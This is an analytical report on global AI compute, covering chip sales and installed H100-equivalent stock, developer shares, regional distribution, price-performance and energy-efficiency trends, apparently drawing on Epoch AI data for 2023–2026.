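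Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5× in either direction. The world total should be more accurate than that if the errors for different chip designers are independent. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales at over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two thirds of the world total, so a mistake about Nvidia's prices would affect the estimate for most of the world's stock. Surveys of data centers provide a partial check. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

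### Sold chips and running chips

About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, the stock running at the end of December equals everything sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, the running stock falls to about 12 million. Because sales are growing so fast, each extra quarter of delay lowers the estimate by a fifth or more.

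CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year that it happened "within weeks". This favours the higher figure. However, Nvidia may book a sale when it supplies a server maker, before the cloud company receives anything, so the full delay can be longer than the installation time.

Old chips make up only a small share of the world's AI compute. The world added about 2.7 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and the total stock tripled during 2025. These growth rates imply that the world had only about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2023. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the 2025 total would be about 9% lower.

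### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, while Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate 2.5× a year since 2024. Both rates are for compute sold per quarter, although Emberson's title suggests the whole stock.

The rates differ because the fits start at different dates. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, and compute sold per quarter grew roughly 6×. One year at 6× and two years at 2.5× multiply to 37.5×, an average of 3.3× per year. The exact match is partly luck, because a real fit weights every quarter, but one exceptional year is enough to explain the difference between the rates.

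*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the longer fit a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, which excludes 2.5×. The interval is based on a single slope for the whole period, but the slope has changed, so the more recent rate is better for forecasting.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Growth in a single quarter, whether fast or slow, is a poor guide to the trend. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) found that TPU shipments, measured in H100e, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

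To get from sales to the stock, start with the amount added in the latest year. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it was 6.7 million at the start of the year, and designers added 13.3 million. At 2.5× a year, they add 33.3 million in 2026 and 83.3 million in 2027. The stock is then 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. Its growth from one year to the next is

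growth of the stock = 1 + g × (last year's additions ÷ stock at the end of last year)

where g is the growth in yearly additions. For 2026 this gives 1 + 2.5 × 13.3 ÷ 20, or 2.67×, and for 2027 it gives 2.56×. The stock tripled in 2025 because it was still small after the surge. As it gets larger, its growth slows towards the growth of sales, 2.5×, and would settle there if sales kept growing at that rate.

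The choice between the two fitted rates makes a large difference within two years:

| Growth in yearly additions | Stock at end of 2026 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Growth of stock in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (sales stay flat) | 33 | 47 | 1.4× |
| 2× | 47 | 100 | 2.1× |
| 2.5× | 53 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 3.3× | 64 | 209 | 3.3× |

A newer estimate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the growth in compute capacity at 2.6× over a year. If the stock of chips grew at that rate, cumulative sales rose from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to about 42 million in September 2026. The 2.5× projection gives the same figure if sales rise steadily each quarter. These figures count chips sold rather than chips running, so the number running at the end of 2026 would be nearer 42 million than 53 million.

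### Who uses the chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power for the end of 2023. That figure tripled to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Converting power into H100 equivalents (H100e) requires guessing which chips draw it. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100e. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack needs about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.5 H100e, so one megawatt runs 1,210 H100e.

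OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that its purchases follow Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation. For the end of 2025 this implies about three H100s or H200s for every two Blackwells, or 945 H100e per megawatt:

1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model, which also includes some older chips, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 103,000 and 386,000 for the two earlier dates. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore rose 17-fold in two years while its power rose 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Applying the H100's ratio of computing capacity to power to the 2025 power figure would give 1.3 million, which is a quarter too low.

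The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity also depends on what the company meant by "gigawatt". Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the power of the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the power of whole sites, including cooling, its total at the end of 2025 would be just over 1 million H100e.

Spending on rented chips gives a second estimate:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

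By this method, OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power estimate. The calculation has to use the spending rate on the date in question, which for a fast-growing company is well above the year's average. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024, but by December its rate was probably about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour each, that pays for 209,000 H100e, while the full-year total would give only 146,000.

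The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming a lag of one quarter.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
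| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. If only 12 million were running, the share would be about half, but the estimates for Google and Meta already assume a lag of about three months, and a longer lag would lower them. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore probably used by others or for other purposes. The other users and uses that Epoch AI lists are smaller language model developers, companies serving freely available models, and systems that generate images or choose which posts and advertisements people see.

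The quality of the evidence varies widely between developers. Anthropic's figure starts from a competitor's estimate, in a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Both could be true if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or if its Trainium chips and TPUs were cheaper to rent. Amazon's site in Indiana, which was widely reported to be for Anthropic, provides a partial check. It held about 470,000 H100e in Trainium2 chips.

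The DeepMind and Meta figures depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 1.6 million H100e

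Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory uses about half of the company's running chips and its recommendation systems use the other half. It calls this estimate rough too.

Each company's total also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, and including that capacity could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies sell access to its models, so Epoch AI includes that capacity in Anthropic's figure.

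These shares have changed since. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the capacity at Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, which is the older of SpaceXAI's two large sites in Memphis. Anyone who counts each developer's chips from lists of site owners would now credit those chips to the wrong company or count them twice.

Recent figures also show Anthropic catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's spending grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's grew 3× a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

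When prices rise, spending grows faster than the number of chips. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report on Anthropic's filing, the $9.9 billion in third-quarter compute and infrastructure spending includes $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts for the same capacity. At an average of $2 per H100e-hour, that rate of spending, $39.6 billion a year, pays for 2.3 million H100e. At $3 it pays for 1.5 million, hardly more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Estimating how many chips Anthropic gained therefore requires the average price as well as total spending.

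OpenAI's capacity grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock of AI chips. A developer can keep growing faster than the stock only until it and its competitors use most of the chips.

### Research, final training runs and serving

Developers use their chips to do research, train the models they release, and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes all training, and inference. R&D's share was larger in 2024.

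Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's split between R&D and inference compute from press reports of its finances. It counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 as R&D compute. A reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion means serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. R&D therefore took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. The $2.7 billion figure for inference is probably a little high, because the cost of serving customers can include more than chips.

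Final training runs account for a much smaller share of developers' compute spending than the label "R&D" suggests. To estimate the cost of these runs, Epoch AI matches a period's compute spending with the models a developer released one quarter later, then converts those models' training compute from FLOP into dollars. It has done this for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. It found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

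A rough calculation for Anthropic supports the same conclusion. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes 35 million chip-hours with 8-bit arithmetic, or 70 million with 16-bit. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $70 million to $140 million, or 2% to 3% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025. Ten such runs would take between a sixth and a third of that spending. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than one such run, and the company's budget had grown by then.

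Outsiders can't infer the size of a developer's next model from the number of chips the developer has, because the same chips could support one very large training run or dozens of small runs and many experiments. Developers can also move chips from research to inference when demand rises, so their inference capacity can temporarily grow faster than their total number of chips.

### Where the chips are

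Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to trace where chips end up, and found that since 2022 the US has received 72% of the compute and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself.

China's large data centres show a similar gap. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and belongs to the company, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100e, so Horinger has roughly 105,000, about as much as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2023.

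China's 10% share of the hardware is likely to understate what its developers could use, because it counts chips by location. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggling covers only hardware physically moved into China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which US export controls generally allowed, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers. Chips they rented in Malaysia or Japan, for example, count towards those countries' shares.

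The United States has since restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it can identify the real customer behind a rental contract. If the rule works, Chinese developers would have less compute even if China's share of the world's chips stayed the same. The data centres that had served them would then have capacity to rent to others.

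## Measuring what a dollar of chips buys

The computing power a budget adds to the world's stock of chips depends on price-performance, which is the peak chip speed a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Other estimates range from about 25% to 60% a year, mostly because analysts measure performance, choose prices and average across chips in different ways.

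### Performance, price and weighting

Chips work in different number formats, so Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, or 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations. At 16 bits it does half as many operations a second on numbers twice as long, so the product is the same.

The price is for the chip without its server. Epoch AI uses its estimate of what buyers pay for Nvidia's chips, and what Google and Amazon pay suppliers for their own chips. The last column compares each chip with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

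| Chip | Estimated price | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.6 |
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 0.8 |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 1.0 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.3 |
| GB200, per GPU | $33,000–42,000 | 1.8 |
| GB300, per GPU | $38,000–49,000 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e (sixth generation) | $3,400–5,000 | 5.9 |
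| TPU v7 (seventh generation) | $9,800–14,700 | 5.0 |

The GB200 performs 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, or 4 × 10^16 bit-operations a second. At a mid-range price of $37,200, that is 1.08 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar, 1.8 times the H100's 6.1 × 10^11.

The last step is to average over everything sold in a quarter:

performance per dollar = total bit-operations per second sold ÷ total spending

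This is the same as averaging the chips' scores, weighted by each chip's share of spending. A chip with a small share therefore has little effect on the average, however good its score.

### From two quarters to a trend

The table works through the first and last quarters of Epoch AI's series, with spending in billions of 2025 dollars.

| Quarter | Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending | Product |
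|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | A100 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| | **Total** | | **3.78** | **3.47** |
| 2025 Q4 | H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.87 |
| | TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.78 |
| | **Total** | | **60.12** | **139.77** |

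Dividing the totals gives 0.92 for the first quarter of 2023 and 2.32 for the fourth quarter of 2025. A simple average of the six scores in the later quarter would be 2.96, or 27% too high, because it gives $1.6 billion of TPUs the same weight as $32 billion of GB300s.

The average grew by a factor of 2.53 between the first and last quarters, which are 2.75 years apart, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's 49% is higher because it comes from a line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly values. The average stayed low through 2023 and the first half of 2024, which pulls the early part of the line down. The line starts at 0.71, well below the actual 0.92, and ends at 2.13, slightly below the actual 2.32.

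Neither rate describes a typical year. Price-performance grew about 6% a year up to mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s. It then rose from 1.03 to 2.27 in the year to the third quarter of 2025, as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, but by only 2% the next quarter. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Growth between endpoints is 68% a year when measured from the first quarter of 2024 instead of the first quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the twelve quarters, which cover little more than one change of chip generation. The interval doesn't account for errors in the prices and speeds.

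Epoch AI also holds each chip's price constant, except for the H100 and H200. Almost all of the measured growth therefore comes from buyers moving to different chips, and the method would not capture a price rise on an existing chip during a shortage. The GB300's price is also uncertain, and the average for the last quarter of 2025 varies from about 2.1 to 2.5 across its price range.

### Where the gain comes from

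Some of the growth in computation per dollar has come from shorter number formats. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. This compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed, so a factor of 2 comes from the format and 8.5 from everything else. Epoch AI thinks developers have already taken most of the easy gains from shorter formats, since 4 or 8 bits leave little room to shrink further.

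Counting bit-operations is supposed to remove this effect, but it can't do so fully for the GB300, whose speed triples when precision drops from 8 bits to 4. Multiplying speed by bits gives 15 petaFLOP/s × 4 = 60 at 4 bits and 5 × 8 = 40 at 8 bits, and the GB300's score of 2.33 only makes sense with the 4-bit figure. Scored at 8 bits, it would get about 1.55 and be worse value than the cheaper GB200. That change alone would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.32 to 1.91 and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

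The right rate depends on how much work runs in 4-bit numbers. IFP, a US policy institute, thought some developers might use Blackwell's low-precision features in 2026 but had not yet seen evidence of anyone doing so at scale. Developers who move from 8-bit work on H100s to 4-bit work on GB300s get about 4.6 times as many operations per dollar, a larger gain than either rate implies.

The step from the H100 to the GB200 shows the other sources of gain. The GB200's GPU is 2.53 times as fast at 8 bits, partly because it has two large pieces of processor silicon where the H100 has one. Each piece is only 1.26 times as fast, due to better design and manufacturing. A larger chip isn't better value in itself, since the buyer pays for the extra silicon. But the price per piece also fell, from $26,000 to about $18,600, so each dollar buys 1.4 times as many pieces. Together, the two gains multiply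 to about 1.77.

Some of that lower price may reflect a thinner profit margin, but outsiders can't separate the effect of margins from that of lower production costs. The H100 is a clearer case, because Epoch AI's price for it and the H200 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though the H200, with its extra memory, costs about $1,000 more to make. Buyers got 15% more computing power per dollar without any improvement in the arithmetic circuits.

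Lower margins could raise performance per dollar by more than this. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the Blackwell GPU in its standalone form, costs about $6,400 to make. At a 75% gross margin it sells for $25,600. At 60%, roughly what Broadcom earns on TPUs, it would sell for $16,000, and the same chip would deliver 60% more performance per dollar. Nvidia couldn't give up its whole margin, because the margin also has to cover research and software, which Epoch AI's production estimate leaves out. In a shortage, it also has little reason to give up any of it.

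### Older estimates

Before the 2026 figure of 49% a year, the usual estimate was about 30%. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips still gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The longer series averages over many generations of chips, while the series since 2023 contains one large jump.

The older estimates also used different prices and weights. Epoch AI priced leading Nvidia GPUs at launch by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so the figure included the server and its internal connections as well as the chip. It then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index and counted each GPU model once, regardless of sales.

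Measured progress also depends on number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots 32-bit speed, which modern AI training mostly doesn't use. Chip designers have focused on shorter formats, so a 32-bit series misses much of what AI buyers pay for. Comparing only flagship chips at their best formats, however, overstates progress. The 17-fold gain from the P100 to the H100 over six years works out to 60% a year, or 43% without the change of format.

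Performance per dollar improves more slowly for whole systems than for chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year from 2019 to 2025 while their hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per dollar rose 25% a year. That rate is a better guide than the chip figure to what a complete machine will cost.

### When peak speed per dollar misleads

Peak speed per dollar doesn't account for memory. The seventh-generation TPU scores 5.0 on this measure, slightly worse than the sixth generation's 5.9, but part of its higher price pays for much more memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an inference index that counts memory. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×, so peak speed per dollar has recently understated the improvement for this kind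 of work.

Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer, because the estimates use what the two companies pay their suppliers. If Google pays the middle estimate of $4,100 for a TPU v6e and Broadcom's margin is 60%, the chip costs about $1,640 to make. At Nvidia's 75% margin it would sell for $6,560, and its score would drop from 5.9 to 3.7, still well above the GB300's. Counting only the Nvidia chips named in the worked table raises growth between the endpoints from 40% to 46% a year, because cheap custom chips took a larger share of spending in early 2023 than in late 2025.

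The TPU figures are also less certain than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records one revision that raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% but their estimated total cost by less than 3%, which raised their estimated price-performance by about a third.

Purchase prices are a poor guide to rental prices, which can rise while price-performance improves, if running chips are scarce enough.

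### Rubin, the newest TPUs and the price of memory

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* put those sales at about 20% of the company's data centre revenue for the quarter. Morgan Stanley estimates a price of $55,000 per GPU and $7.8 million for a rack of 72, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The research firm DigiTimes puts the rack price at up to $8.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The research firm Bernstein has the highest estimate, $9.1 million, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*.

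The table combines these prices with NVIDIA's dense speeds, and uses a GB300 price of $43,000 per GPU or $4 million per rack. A figure above 1 means that a dollar buys more with Rubin than with the GB300.

| Number format | Speed, Rubin ÷ GB300 | Per dollar, GPU alone | Per dollar, rack at $7.8M | Per dollar, rack at $9.1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 8-bit | 3.5 | 2.74 | 1.79 | 1.54 |
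| 4-bit | 2.3 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 1.03 |

An analyst could use this table to argue that Rubin nearly triples the computing a dollar buys, or that Rubin cuts it by 30%. The 8-bit rack figures are the most useful for large training runs, since most of these use 8-bit numbers and the GPUs can't run without the rest of the rack. The rack figures also depend on the price of the older GB300 rack. The bank HSBC estimated that price at only $3 million, and using its estimate would lower every rack figure by a quarter.

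Higher memory prices explain part of the gap between the GPU and rack columns. Bernstein expects the memory and storage in a Rubin rack to cost $3.2 million, compared with about $2 million at older prices. Without that increase, the rack would cost $7.9 million and the 8-bit gain would be a factor of 1.77 instead of 1.54. The increase therefore reduces what a dollar buys by about 13%, but 8-bit compute per dollar still improves.

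The loss could also show up in the price of the GPU. Bernstein forecasts that the newest high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, will rise from $16.6 to about $53 per gigabyte by 2027. It expects Nvidia to pass the cost on, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein's breakdown lists this memory separately from the $55,000, at about $15,000 per GPU. If customers pay both, a Rubin GPU costs $70,000 and its 8-bit gain per dollar over the GB300 falls from 2.74 to 2.15.

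Nvidia can also respond by installing less memory. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) cites a report from the brokerage GF Securities that the company is sharply reducing the memory in its Rubin racks to save money. This would make each rack cheaper without changing its peak speed, so measured price-performance would improve even though the rack had less memory.

Google's newest TPUs raise the same problem with number formats. Vahdat announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon" in November 2026. According to All About Circuits, Google says the 8t has 2.7 times the training price-performance of the seventh generation, and the 8i has 80% better inference price-performance.

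A group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips delivers 121 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s), or 12.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. The seventh-generation TPU delivers 42.5 exaFLOP/s from 9,216 chips, or 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. The 8t is therefore 2.7 times as fast per chip, which matches the improvement in price-performance that Google claims. But the 8t's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, according to StorageReview, while the older chip's is for 8-bit. Tom's Hardware reports that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's throughput, so at 8 bits the 8t is only about 1.4 times as fast per chip. If Google's claim rests on these speeds, a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers will get about half the advertised performance per dollar.

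Rubin's effect on the yearly trend depends on how quickly it comes to account for most spending. GB300s first made up more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. If Rubin reaches that share by mid-2027, the 8-bit rack gains of 1.54x to 1.79x, spread over 18 months, amount to 33% to 47% a year. For a buyer whose work already runs in 4-bit numbers, the same calculation gives 2% to 13% a year.

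## Measuring energy efficiency

A data centre can't draw more power than its grid connection and electrical equipment allow, so its computing capacity depends on how much work its chips do with each unit of energy. The usual measure is operations per joule, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule per second. Epoch AI's long-run estimate is that leading chips improve by about 40% a year on this measure. A chip's measured efficiency can vary several-fold depending on the number format and how much of the surrounding equipment the analyst includes.

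### From the chip to the whole site

Chip-level efficiency is peak speed divided by the rated power of the processor and its memory. Server-level efficiency also counts the power used by other parts in the same box or rack, and site-level efficiency adds networking between racks, cooling and electrical losses.

For a GB200 system at full load, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs. All the computing equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 40% of the total. The table applies these ratios to peak 8-bit speed. For the H100, it uses a server power of 1,275 watts per GPU, then the same ratios for the other computing equipment and the whole site.

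| Power counted | H100 (trillion operations per joule) | GB200 (trillion operations per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Server | 1.55 | 2.72 |
| All computing equipment | 1.36 | 2.39 |
| Whole site | 0.97 | 1.71 |

Chip specifications alone understate how much more efficient the GB200 is than the H100. The GB200 does 1.47 times as much work per joule when only the chip's power is counted, and 1.75 times as much when the whole site's power is counted. The second figure is higher because the rest of the server adds 82% to an H100's power but only 53% to a GB200's.

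Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its computing power. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts PUE at 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's electricity use by a quarter if its computing power stays the same. Owners usually quote a yearly average, while Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 applies at full load. PUE can also miss waste inside servers, because the power for their fans counts as computing power.

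All these figures assume peak speed, so estimating the energy of a real job also requires utilisation:

energy in joules = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per joule for the site × utilisation)

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On H100s running at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, that would use 1.3 × 10^15 joules, or 0.36 terawatt-hours (TWh). Epoch AI estimates 0.31 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Using 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the calculated figure, so the close match depends on assuming 8-bit numbers.

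### Five generations of Nvidia chips

The next table divides each GPU's dense peak speed by its rated power. The last three columns are in trillions of operations per joule.

| GPU | Year announced | Rated power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 0.42 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.56 | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | – |
| GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.33 |
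| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

The A100's 8-bit figure is for integer operations. The table leaves out its 4-bit integer mode, which Nvidia dropped from the H100. Rubin's power draw is the least certain input. Reported values range from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the operating mode. The full advertised speed probably requires the higher-power mode, so the lower efficiency figures are safer to use.

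From the V100 to the GB200, energy efficiency rose 5-fold at 16 bits, or 26% a year over seven years. With each chip measured at its lowest-precision format, it rose 20-fold, or 53% a year, so the shorter format accounts for a factor of 4. The gap is wider for Rubin, which is 4 to 5 times as efficient as the V100 at 16 bits and 37 to 47 times as efficient at the lowest precision. At 16 bits, Rubin is at most slightly more efficient than the GB200, and may be less efficient, because Nvidia used the new silicon mainly to speed up shorter formats.

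For a developer who trained in 8-bit numbers on H100s and will do the same on Rubin, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 in four years, or 28% to 36% a year. Neither of the earlier comparisons suits this case.

The power and speed figures used to calculate efficiency must also come from the same version of a chip. The IEA gives 1,000 watts for a Blackwell GPU, which matches a slower version than the one in the GB200 rack. Combining that power figure with the GB200's speed would overstate the GB200's efficiency by 20%.

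The 40% trend comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Such a rate is sensitive to the starting point. Starting the 16-bit comparison with the P100 instead of the V100 raises the growth rate from 26% to 53% a year. The V100, released a year after the P100, did about six times as many 16-bit operations per joule because it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

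The IEA puts the improvement in hardware energy efficiency at 30% to 40% a year over the past decade and adds that the gains are slowing. Its figure relies on Epoch AI's hardware data, so it is not an independent measurement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers had grown 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

### Checking the trend against companies and sites

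Dividing OpenAI's reported power by Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips gives about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. Efficiency therefore rose by about a third a year. This fits a change from A100s and H100s to Blackwells, since an H100 with its share of computing equipment needs 1.45 kilowatts per H100e and a GB200 needs 0.83.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the number of chips from the same power figures. Power therefore cancels out when the number of chips is divided by it, and the calculated efficiency depends only on the chips' specifications and the assumed mix of chips. If OpenAI had reported twice as many gigawatts on both dates, the calculated efficiency would be the same.

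Estimating OpenAI's chips from its cloud spending avoids this circularity, but the result is too rough to show a trend. It implies 1.19 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2024, well below what an H100 needs. Few Blackwells were running then, so the spending method probably overestimated the number of chips that year.

Growth in the largest sites gives another comparison. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In yearly terms:

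2^(12 ÷ 7) ÷ 2^(12 ÷ 10) = 3.28 ÷ 2.30 = 1.43

That is 43% a year, close to the long-run trend. But the published doubling times are rounded, and if the true ones lie within half a month of them, the result could be anywhere from 26% to 63%. The records for power and computing capacity can also belong to different sites. In November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site led in power and Colossus 2 in computing capacity.

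This comparison also relies on specifications. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that analysts estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment or, when they know which chips it uses, by multiplying the number of chips by server power. About 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a typical error for one site can be as large as a year's progress in efficiency. Both comparisons show that Epoch AI's figures are consistent with each other, but an independent test would need metered electricity and a record of the operations performed on the same machines.

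### Energy per request

Energy per request is often a more useful measure than energy per floating-point operation because it shows how much energy it takes to answer a user. The table combines company disclosures and outside estimates collected by Our World in Data and the IEA. The IEA's figures cover only the GPUs. The others are meant to include servers and cooling, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave no breakdown of the ChatGPT figure.

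| Request | Energy (watt-hours) | Power counted |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | Servers and cooling |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 | No breakdown |
| Chat query with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 | Servers and cooling |
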